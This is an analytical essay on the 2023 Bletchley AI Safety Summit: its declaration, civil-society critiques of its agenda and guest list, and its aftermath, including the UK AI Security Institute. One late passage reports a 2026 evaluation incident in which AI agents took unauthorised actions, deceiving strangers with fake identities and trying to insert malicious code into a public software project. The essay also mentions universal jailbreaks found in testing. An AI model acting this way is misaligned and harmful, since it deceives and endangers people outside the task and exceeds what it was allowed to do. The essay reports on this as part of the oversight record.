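# Tech Policy Press on the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

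## The summit, its declaration and the publication that assessed it

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners attended. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk. Tech Policy Press, an American nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, has published assessments of the summit and its results by staff and outside writers since November 2023.

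### Two days at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called the summit and focused it on "frontier AI", the organisers' term for the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose dangerous abilities may not yet be known. In late 2023 that meant systems on the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* set out five objectives: to reach a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI, agree a process for international collaboration, discuss what individual organisations should do to make frontier models safer, find areas for joint research (including how to evaluate what a model can do), and show how safe development would let people use AI for good.

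The UK government published those objectives on 4 September, eight weeks before the summit. In another paper, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), it limited the event to risks from the most recent advances in AI. The hosts had therefore set the scope before any delegate arrived, and guests who thought other risks were more pressing had to argue for them under an agenda about frontier AI.

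Matt Clifford, an investor who helped to plan the summit, wrote on X that there would be around 100 attendees, split roughly between cabinet ministers, chief executives of AI companies, academics and civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, trade unions and charities). UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported that Clifford attributed the limit to Bletchley Park's small size and the organisers' wish for a tightly focused meeting. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives a higher official count of approximately 150 representatives.

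The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* list of confirmed attendees (2023) shows the mix of participants by organisation, not by individual. Besides the host, it includes 27 governments, seven multilateral bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD, about 40 companies and industry groups, and 46 entries under "academia and civil society". Many of the entries in that last category are universities, academies and research institutes. The category also includes critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, and groups concerned with catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety. It includes a British public funding body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, but no trade union.

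The first day was the more open of the two. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* programme (2023), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened a plenary session, and delegates then broke into roundtables, four before the next four. The first four each took a type of risk:

- misuse of frontier models, for instance in biological or cyber attacks;
- unpredictable leaps in what models can do as developers scale them up;
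- loss of human control over very advanced systems;
- the integration of frontier AI into society, under which the organisers grouped election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality.

The other four roundtables discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do. A panel on AI in education closed the day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* summaries of the first day (2023), which also record each table's findings, list Canadian and Singaporean ministers, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University among the chairs.

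The second day was smaller. According to the programme, the prime minister would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while Donelan met other countries' ministers. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) described two sessions led by Sunak, the first for governments and international bodies on priorities for the next five years, and the second joined by the leading AI companies. The leaders' talks produced an agreement on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* statement (2023) lists the parties: ten countries, the European Union, and ten industry participants including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists no civil society organisation, although according to the chair's summary, civil society representatives met with leaders and developers that day.

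The UK government's summaries of the second day, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), record three ministerial roundtables led by Donelan, the deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden and the foreign secretary James Cleverly. Ministers talked about skills, public services, climate and development, and some raised the threat of deepfakes to the many elections due in 2024.

Accounts differed on whether China attended the second day of the summit. It had attended the first day and agreed to the declaration. Quartz then reported that China had stayed away from the second day, which the British government had described as a meeting of countries "with shared values". A day later the Chinese science ministry said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day. The Japan Times (2023) noted that Britain had not listed China among the participants and had left it out of the group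 photograph. The two accounts are compatible if Wu met with the ministers and not with Sunak's group. China is not on the list of governments behind the testing agreement.

### What the governments agreed

The British government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration and the summit's attendance list each include 28 countries, but Chile appears only in the declaration and New Zealand only on the attendance list. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

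The declaration opens with the opportunities AI offers. The signatories write that it could "transform and enhance human wellbeing, peace and prosperity", and they name health, education, food security, clean energy and climate among the fields that stand to gain. They also accept that AI poses "significant risks", including in areas where it is already used, such as housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice. They say that fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and human oversight need attention, as does AI's capacity to produce deceptive content, and they call all of these issues "critically important". The declaration thus addresses present-day harms, but for these the governments mostly "welcome" efforts under way elsewhere and keep their own new agenda for frontier AI.

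The declaration next defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes "relevant specific narrow AI", meaning a system built for one kind of task, if its abilities could cause harm at that level. The definition relies on comparison with other models and gives no threshold of computing power, test score or list of dangerous abilities, so a regulator could not use it to decide whether a given model qualifies. The word "today" is also ambiguous. It could mean the time of reading, so that the bar rises with each new generation of models, or it could mean November 2023, in which case a great many later systems clear the bar. This ambiguity would matter a lot in a law but hardly matters in a statement of shared concern.

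The signatories identify two sources of danger from this category, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system pursues something other than what its makers or users wanted. They link both to the fact that nobody fully understands what these models can do and their behaviour is hard to predict. They are "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they mention disinformation as a risk that frontier systems may amplify. The document's strongest phrase warns of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear.

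One paragraph of the declaration states that those who build frontier systems, especially unusually powerful and potentially harmful ones, have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. The governments "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Only states and the European Union signed the declaration, so the paragraph records what governments expect of companies without committing companies to meet those expectations or governments to enforce them.

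The declaration sets out two lines of cooperation. The first is to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern" and build a common scientific, evidence-based understanding of them as capabilities grow. The second is for each country to build its own risk-based policies, which may include transparency from developers, evaluation metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise. The drafters took care to protect national discretion, so countries collaborate "as appropriate" and their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

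How much of this commits anyone to anything? Most of the verbs are soft ones: the signatories affirm, welcome, recognise, note and encourage. Four times they use the firmer "resolve", and those are the places to look for promises. They resolve:

- to work together, through existing international forums and other initiatives, to ensure AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible";
- to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks, and to widen it to further countries;
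- to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety";
- to "sustain an inclusive global dialogue" and continue research on frontier safety.

These four promises are to cooperate, to study and to keep talking. None has a budget, a deadline or a body to check compliance, and the second qualifies action on risks with the words "as appropriate". The only date is in the closing line, where the countries look forward to meeting again in 2024. A government could keep all four promises without passing a law or examining a single model, and it would probably have to leave the talks altogether, or come close to it, to break them.

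In the chair's summary, the UK government made the stronger claim that the declaration "committed countries to further collaborate" on a shared scientific understanding of the risks. That is fair if a political promise counts as a commitment. Two outlets other than Tech Policy Press were more reserved. The trade publication UKTN (2023) called the declaration "more of a symbolic first step than roadmap" and noted that it is not legally binding, but considered it a notable achievement that both the United States and China signed. In TIME, Perrigo's (2023) *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* ran under a headline about "Limited, but Meaningful, Progress".

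### Tech Policy Press

Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press and at first paid for much of it themselves. Hendrix is its chief executive and editor, and Jones chairs the board. Hendrix came from NYC Media Lab, after more than a decade at The Economist, partly in business development. In *Solana Larsen Named Managing Editor of Tech Policy Press*, Hendrix (2026) introduced Larsen, the new second-in-command, who had spent years at Mozilla and at Global Voices, a network of citizen journalists.

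In *About Us*, Tech Policy Press' staff write that they seek to advance "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy". Their list of key concerns includes concentrated power, labour markets, privacy, geopolitics, racism and oppression, and elections, but not catastrophic accidents or loss of control over AI. This suggests which faults its editors and writers were most likely to notice in a summit about frontier risk that technology companies attended, though it does not discredit the publication's coverage of Bletchley.

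Foundations and readers provide most of Tech Policy Press's funding. The only grants it lists for 2023, the year of the summit, came from Reset.tech. Its longer list for 2024 and 2025 includes the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations and a charitable donation from the search company DuckDuckGo. The MacArthur Foundation lists grants to the publication of $300,000 over two years from 2024 and $600,000 over three years from 2026, as the publication expands its work on AI. Tech Policy Press sells no business sponsorships and names donors above $5,000 in its public filings. It says donors have no part in editorial decisions and discloses that some contributors work for organisations that share its funders.

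Tech Policy Press publishes several kinds of work, which carry different weight as evidence of its own views. Staff, fellows and occasional commissioned writers produce reporting. Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer (2025), in *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows*, announced nine such fellows. Outside contributors write most of the analyses and Perspectives, which Tech Policy Press' *Contributor Guidelines* distinguish. An analysis gives context and evidence on a policy debate so that readers understand what is at stake, while a Perspective is an argument about "what should or shouldn't be happening and what can be done about it". On the podcast, Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show*, Hendrix interviews guests, whose answers are their own.

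Contributors submit finished drafts, usually of 800 to 1,500 words, and are not paid. They must disclose relevant affiliations and funding. Editors check for accuracy, clarity and length, and reject far more drafts than they publish. The guidelines attribute the views in an article to its author, not to the publication, its board or its masthead. The Tech Policy Press *Republication policy* requires anyone who reprints an article to credit every author as well as the publication. Editors still use judgment in choosing articles, so a long run of similar ones would indicate what they think deserves an audience, but one article cannot show that Tech Policy Press holds a view.

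Two articles on Bletchley's aftermath differ in how clearly they are marked as opinion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, assess the AI institute that Britain launched at the summit. Their article has a Perspective label above the headline and a note that they write "in their personal capacity", so they speak for neither their employers nor the publication. Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023), in *Minding the AI Power Gap*, wrote about inequality in AI governance two weeks after the summit. Their article has no such label, only a note of their affiliations, which include the think tank New America. New America lists the article as "Article/Op-Ed". For articles from 2023, the byline is often a better guide than the format to whose views an article expresses.

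Assessments of the summit, in Tech Policy Press and elsewhere, return to three questions: whether it addressed the right risks, whether the right people were present, and whether it had lasting results. Civil society groups had pressed the first two points in an open letter before the summit began. The third could be answered only once the institute, the testing agreement and the later summits had a record to examine.

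## The dispute over which risks were discussed and who was invited

Tech Policy Press previewed the summit on 31 October 2023, the day before it opened, with little criticism of the agenda or the guest list. Miller (2023), in *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!*, listed Bletchley among the week's events, along with President Biden's executive order on AI, a voluntary code of conduct from the G7 group of large industrial democracies, and two Senate forums. Drawing on a guest list in the Financial Times, Miller, then a staff writer, noted the company leaders who were coming, the officials from Ireland and Kenya, and the absence of Biden, Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau. She assessed only the week as a whole, writing that leaders were giving the impression of taking AI seriously but that it remained to be seen whether effective governance would follow.

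A day earlier, more than 100 organisations and individuals had criticised the summit in an open letter. Miller does not mention the letter, so her preview cannot count as support for their complaint.

A month later, Patlan and Lau (2023), in *November 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported on a speech that Kamala Harris, then vice president, gave at the American embassy in London. Harris argued that discrimination by AI systems and AI's threats to democracy should also count as existential threats. She was one of the summit's most senior guests, so discomfort with its emphasis extended beyond the people Sunak had left out.

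### "Minding the AI Power Gap"

The fullest critique came on 17 November from Gruver-Barr, a former science attaché for the British and Québec governments, and LaForge, a policy analyst at New America. They still welcome the summit as part of a "refreshing course correction", since governments had failed to agree on rules for cyberattacks, data protection and algorithmic decision-making before the damage was done.

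They treat Bletchley as one of several efforts with the same weakness. The others include the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which had just produced the code of conduct, a new 32-member United Nations expert advisory body, and the Frontier Model Forum, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes as an industry body formed by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. They say these processes mostly admit Western democracies and their allies, a few well-known academics and large technology companies. They partly exempt the UN body because the UN had promised an open process and could make the gap between countries its main subject.

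Gruver-Barr and LaForge attribute the narrow choice of risks to the people with the loudest voices. They call one camp the "Doomsayers", who fear a rogue AI, and another the "Warriors", who want to contain the spread of AI for national security reasons. Both camps tend to liken AI to nuclear technology, which would explain why the International Atomic Energy Agency is the favourite model for a global AI regulator. Gruver-Barr and LaForge accept that some security concerns are real and that powerful states and companies will have to lead, but they disagree with the order of priority.

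They think the most urgent risk is that AI will widen existing inequalities. Biased facial recognition and scoring systems already harm minorities in Brazil, the United States and China. Content moderation and data labelling add to the number of insecure, badly paid jobs, and low-wage workers are the most at risk of losing their jobs to AI. They also cite a McKinsey Global Institute projection that rich countries could see up to five times the net economic benefit of developing ones by 2030. They expect the resulting rifts to feed populism, migration and conflict that rich countries will not be able to keep outside their borders.

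This evidence is uneven. The biased systems are in use, and they alone could support much of a critic's case against the summit. The fivefold gap is the highest figure in a projected range. The step from unequal AI to migration and war is a forecast, supported mainly by comparisons with the pandemic and present migration. The forecast may well be right, but the authors dismiss rogue AI as "speculative" without applying the same test to their own long chain of consequences.

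They want experts from developing countries and under-represented groups to take part as equals, and ethicists, social scientists and lawyers to join the engineers. They do not expect rich countries to pay compensation, since those countries have fallen billions of dollars short on their climate pledges. They look instead to institutions that spread capacity. Since 2009, the Belmont Forum, a group of research funders and science councils, has paid out hundreds of millions of euros to more than 130 environmental projects with scientists from 90 countries. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has helped immunise nearly 900 million children and built up health systems. An equivalent for AI would help poorer countries obtain data, infrastructure and finance.

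The last remedy Gruver-Barr and LaForge propose is openness, which conflicts with the summit's agenda. They write that AI "is not a weapon of mass destruction; it is software", and they oppose pauses in development, limits on the spread of models, and licences for developers, which they say would protect the largest companies from new competitors. Open data and code, they argue, would let outsiders look for bias and security flaws.

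That is true, but the organisers were worried about models that could give real help to someone planning a biological attack. A developer could not recall such a model after publishing it, and outside scrutiny would come too late. The case for openness is much stronger for models without such abilities, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it has them.

### The open letter

The letter that Miller left out came out on Monday 30 October. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, organised it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. Cantwell-Corn's press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, listed signatories from well outside the usual technology-policy circle. They included the American, European and international trade union confederations, Amnesty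 International, Liberty, Privacy International, Consumers International and Mozilla.

They told Sunak that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI", and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They also called the summit a closed-door event, too concerned with speculation about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules." They said it neglected problems such as workers being fired by an algorithm, people being profiled unfairly for a loan because of their identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and a few large companies squeezing out small businesses and artists.

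The two complaints support each other. The reasoning is that if only companies and ministers set the agenda, they will choose risks that do not embarrass them, and nobody in the room will object. Kate Bell of the TUC said that it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who decide. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale", while their government talked about apocalyptic risks. The release gives no figures for that scale.

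The signatories also argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". If so, there is no need to choose between the two. The argument holds fairly well for the powers a regulator needs, such as access to a company's records or the right to stop a product. It holds less well for technical work, because auditing a lender for racial bias teaches an inspector little about whether a chatbot can help make a pathogen.

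Rachel Coldicutt wrote that civil society groups had spent the summer trying to widen the summit's scope and make it more transparent. With less than a month to go, she concluded that they had failed. Her team at Promising Trouble organised a rival event, the free AI and Society Forum, in London on 31 October. Another group held a "People's Summit for AI Safety" the day before. In The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023), its organisers criticised the leading role of large technology platforms at Bletchley and released their own research and demands.

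### Testing the charge of exclusion

All of this came before the summit, so the letter could address only the plans. The organisers kept the guest list small because of the venue and the wish for focus, but those reasons do not explain who was invited. The TUC was right to object that no union was on the official list, since a summit with about a hundred places had room for a trade unionist.

The claim that critics had no voice is much weaker. The AI Now Institute signed the open letter, and its executive director took part in the summit on both days. On the second, she made the letter's case about corporate power to government leaders and company executives. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told them they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" over the economy and social institutions. She blamed the accumulation of data, computing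 power, talent and capital in companies that had grown rich on surveillance.

The AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* describes Kak as one of only three civil society representatives at the table. She could speak to the people making the agreement but was not a party to it. The piece also says she praised the commitments to pre-deployment testing, which means examining models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before release.

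Other guests from civil society agreed with the people outside. On the first day a group of them issued a joint statement, *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation. They objected that the hosts had invited only a small subset of those with relevant expertise, and called for regulation of well-established harms, such as those from software that manages workers' pay or decides who receives benefits. Their statement is better evidence than the open letter in one respect, because the signatories had places at the summit and so had no personal grievance about the guest list.

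An article in PoliticsHome went further, saying that no human rights groups attended, that a few civil society members had received last-minute invitations, and that most of those present came from British think tanks and universities. The official list, with its many universities and research institutes, partly supports this. But it also includes the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, so the claim that no human rights groups attended holds only if the term is defined narrowly. Outside organisations also helped lead the discussions. The Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit* was written by the chair of the roundtable on what national policymakers should do. However, technology companies founded that nonprofit, so its role would not satisfy someone worried about the companies' influence.

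The facts about which countries attended fit Gruver-Barr and LaForge's argument less well than their article suggests. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, the groups in which governments had mostly discussed AI until then. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines all signed the declaration.

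Gruver-Barr and LaForge write that most discussion of AI's impacts and regulation takes place in nations with a combined 1.3 billion people, while the 6.7 billion in low- and middle-income countries get little attention. But China and India, both middle-income countries with more than 2.8 billion people between them, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The complaint is accurate about who usually hosts and leads such meetings, but not about who was invited to this summit, which was less exclusively Western than the G7 process they discuss alongside it.

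Attendance is a limited measure of inclusion, however. The UK government's closing summary described the talks as "a broad and inclusive discussion", which may be accurate but doesn't show who wrote the agenda. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, a Perspective in Tech Policy Press, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) distinguish attendance from influence after four summits. They record limited civil society participation at Bletchley and more at Paris and New Delhi, but find that the additional participants mostly got to speak at sessions and panels, and hardly ever helped set the agenda or make decisions. If they are right, a longer guest list in 2023 would not have given the critics the influence they wanted.

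A larger summit might also have had drawbacks. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that the summits have become bloated since 2023, and that solutions will come from smaller meetings of experts or regional groups. That lends some support to the organisers' wish for a small meeting. But Chatham House also reports concern that the New Delhi summit sidelined civil society, which suggests that a summit can grow too large to be effective and still marginalise the same groups.

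### Testing the charge of a narrow agenda

Gruver-Barr and LaForge say the summit dealt "primarily" with misuse and loss of control. Both risks had roundtables on the first day, but so did frontier AI's effects on society, including bias and global inequality. Miller's preview lists "societal harm" as one of four subjects of demonstrations prepared by the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. "Primarily" is therefore fair, and the open letter's "overly focused" is a matter of opinion, but the programme did include present harms.

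Ana Valdivia, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, said in comments published by the University of Oxford that the eight summaries of these tables strongly highlighted the need for AI regulation in Britain. The UK government had agreed the points in the summaries with the chair of each table. It published them as host of the summit and stated that they were not government policy, so they did not commit it to regulation.

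The roundtable on society covered only frontier AI, and that limit matters more than how much of the day the roundtable took up. Programs that rank job applicants or predict where burglaries will happen are usually much simpler systems built for one task, as are most of the letter's examples. Coldicutt pointed out that the government's guidance excluded low-risk narrow systems, and general-purpose models below the frontier, from the summit's scope. Much of the dispute was therefore about which systems the summit should cover, though people often describe it as a dispute between present and future harms.

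Sunak had a reason for focusing on frontier models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts his speech at the Royal Society shortly before the summit, in which he said that the only people testing these models were the people building them, and that even they did not fully understand the technology. This is a good argument for a new public effort on frontier models, because courts and regulators could already examine a hiring or lending decision, at least in principle, while no government had much ability to examine GPT-4. But it does not show that the existing powers over hiring and lending were adequate.

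Sunak had commercial and diplomatic reasons as well. Computer Weekly quotes him saying that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment to Britain, and in June he had spoken of making the country the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. A host who wants that position benefits from a distinct subject, and the G7, the OECD and the United Nations were already working on AI in general. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* presented the summit as a space for focused discussion alongside those efforts.

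This division-of-labour argument depends on other forums covering what the summit left out. Miller's preview gives it some support. Biden's order had sections on workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights, and a Senate forum in Washington was due to discuss AI and jobs with union leaders on the day the summit opened. But the TUC's complaint was about Britain, where its members had, in Bell's words, "yet to be given a seat at the table", and an American forum did not help them.

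The critics reply that attention is scarce. Computer Weekly reports that a panel of experts at a Royal Society event on 25 October said the emphasis that government, developers and the media placed on existential risk was drawing attention away from real-world harms. That is plausible, but hard to prove from one week in which governments produced an unusual amount of policy on both. Showing that the summit displaced other work would require an example of a measure that ministers dropped or delayed because of it, and neither the open letter nor Gruver-Barr and LaForge's article includes one.

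Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, offers a less flattering explanation for the focus in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall, 2023). She suggests that "nebulous long-term risks" may unite governments more easily than divisive problems that already affect their citizens, and may also be better for publicity and share prices. If so, the choice that annoyed campaigners may have helped get China and the United States to sign the same document, since a discussion of biometric surveillance would have been much harder to conclude in two days.

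The declaration the governments signed was broader than the critics had feared. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London who had criticised the attention to existential risk, said he was "pleasantly surprised" by its range, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. A writer in The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* noted that it covered human rights and the UN's development goals, and hoped this was a tacit admission that the existential framing had been too restrictive. The writer thought "safety" had been useful as a politically neutral label, and asked how governments would rank the values they had listed under it.

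Some critics objected to the framing for reasons other than its neglect of bias or jobs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that calling AI an existential threat would undermine support for using it, since no policymaker would fund a technology that might bring catastrophe closer. From an engineering standpoint, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued in AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that frontier models are "unsafe-by-design", because nobody can say what such complex software should and should not do. Dobbe repeated this view in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), in reply to a later international report.

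Not all defenders of the summit's focus believed AI might escape human control. A guest writer in UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) wanted readers to take OpenAI's Sam Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at their word when they warned about AI. Ciaran Martin, in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, conceded that the summit was very easy to criticise but held that it had moved the world forward on AI safety. Another expert in the University of Oxford's collection called Bletchley "a good start", but was much less worried about killer robots than about problems such as disinformation, biased public services and cyberattacks, and wanted a broader conversation that the technology giants could not capture.

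Hall similarly proposed that the next summits, which South Korea and France were due to host, set aside part of the agenda for pressing the technology companies on the safety problems that communities already had.

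## What the summit left behind, judged three years later

Four announcements at Bletchley were concrete enough to check later. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), to test advanced models and research their risks. A group of governments and companies agreed to cooperate on testing models before release. The countries present backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which the British government commissioned from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. South Korea and France would host the next summits. In the chair's summary, the UK government also recorded an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support responsible AI in Africa.

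Only the testing agreement called for substantial action by companies. The governments that backed it were those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the European Union. The participating companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

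The agreement was voluntary, and two official descriptions of it from the same day differ in strength. In the chair's summary, participants "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In the separate statement on testing, they only "recognised the importance" of working together on testing, and governments "plan" to invest in it, share results and develop common methods. That statement sets no penalty and doesn't require anyone to hand over a model. The companies' clearest promise, recorded in the summary, was to support independent testing of "the next iteration of their models".

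In the statement, governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries", a detail that became important in 2026. Most of the companies on the list are American, so this wording gave the United States the strongest claim to test their models, and Britain would test them as a partner.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit in May 2024 was the closest to a sequel, and its promises were also voluntary. Sixteen companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish frameworks explaining what level of risk they would treat as intolerable and how they would stay below it. The ten countries and the European Union behind the Bletchley testing agreement agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

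France named its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and devoted much more of it to investment and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned against excessive regulation.

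Britain and the United States refused for different reasons. Britain complained, in part, that Paris gave too little attention to AI safety, which had been Bletchley's focus, while the American administration had turned against the subject. Still, only 15 months after Bletchley, its host and its most powerful guest would not sign the summit series' main document.

Days later the British government renamed its institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 the government had told the summit it would explore "all the risks, from social harms including bias and misinformation", to loss of control. The change was a loss for the campaigners who had wanted Bletchley to take discrimination seriously. The AI Security Institute still lists human influence and the resilience of society among its research areas, along with cyber misuse,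 alignment and control, but not bias.

The network of institutes also changed its name. Beaumont (2025), then director of the British institute, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. He presented the new name as a sign of commitment to rigorous evidence. It may be, but the name also makes it easier for a government that dislikes talk of safety to stay in the network.

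India hosted the fourth summit, called the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Hickok and colleagues found that by then civil society spoke more often than at Bletchley but still decided little. The series has lasted, although the later hosts did not keep to the original subject.

Bengio's report has been steadier. Now called the International AI Safety Report, it came out in an interim version before the Seoul summit, a first full edition before Paris and a second before New Delhi. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm, and makes no policy recommendations. This has probably helped the report survive, since governments can endorse it without committing to any action.

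### The institute's record

Cavanaugh and Camilleri give the most favourable assessment in Tech Policy Press of any outcome of the summit. In their Perspective of 17 November 2026, they write that founding the institute looks like "a more shrewd bet with each passing day". They point to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacking governments, terrorists trying to turn language models into weapons, and calls for a pause in AI development.

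These events are good evidence that Bletchley's organisers chose a real problem. They are weaker evidence that the institute was effective, since it had existed for more than two years when the hacks happened and did not prevent them. Judging the institute requires looking at what it found and whether anyone acted on it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it "highly effective" and credit it with several results:

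- it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by evaluating frontier models before release;
- AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted its evaluation tools;
- it has brought leading technical staff into government on lower salaries than companies pay;
- ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

The first claim fits the institute's own account. Beaumont wrote that its testing of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. He also wrote that developers had made concrete fixes because of the institute's work. The count gives little idea of how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the companies fixed, but the purpose of such an institute is to find universal jailbreaks before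 criminals do.

The official figures on the institute's size are consistent. Beaumont reported tests of more than 30 of the most advanced models. DSIT (2026), the science and technology department that housed the institute, repeated that number in its annual report and counted over 100 technical staff. The institute gives its budget as £66 million a year. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of two years of testing, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. All of these numbers come from the institute or its parent department, and nobody outside government has audited them.

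The claim about ten other countries is less precise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri link it to the government's announcement of the network agreed in Seoul. Ten countries and the European Union joined that agreement, but Britain was one of the ten, and some of the others had no institute at the time. Other countries did follow Britain's example, and the United States announced its own institute in the same week as the summit. The exact number matters less than whether these institutes can get access to models to test.

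An episode from the summer of 2026 complicates the verdict of "highly effective". The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, with access to the open internet and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the volunteer in charge to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

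According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), this went on from 25 to 28 July before general network monitoring detected it. Staff then stopped the tests within an hour, and they found no evidence of real-world harm. They admitted that nobody had been watching the evaluation live, and that they had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. This was a serious lapse for an organisation that specialises in containing and testing dangerous models, though it disclosed the lapse in unusual detail.

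The same incident bears on the 2023 dispute, in which the open letter's signatories complained about speculation over remote risks. The agent deceived strangers to finish its task, though nobody had told it to, so loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical. However, the institute's staff cautioned that they could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, and fake accounts on a software site are far less serious than human extinction.

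### Access without legal power

The institute's most valuable work is testing models before their release. A developer gives it a model, the staff try to make the model do dangerous things, and the developer can fix what they find before millions of people have access. The institute also tests models after release, but by then anyone else can look for the same weaknesses.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry most that the UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It has relied on goodwill since the summit, and in September 2026 that arrangement failed. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the reason was "Because they're American companies",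 and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give Britain early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned "after 17 days", which is the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had held back a model before the Politico report.

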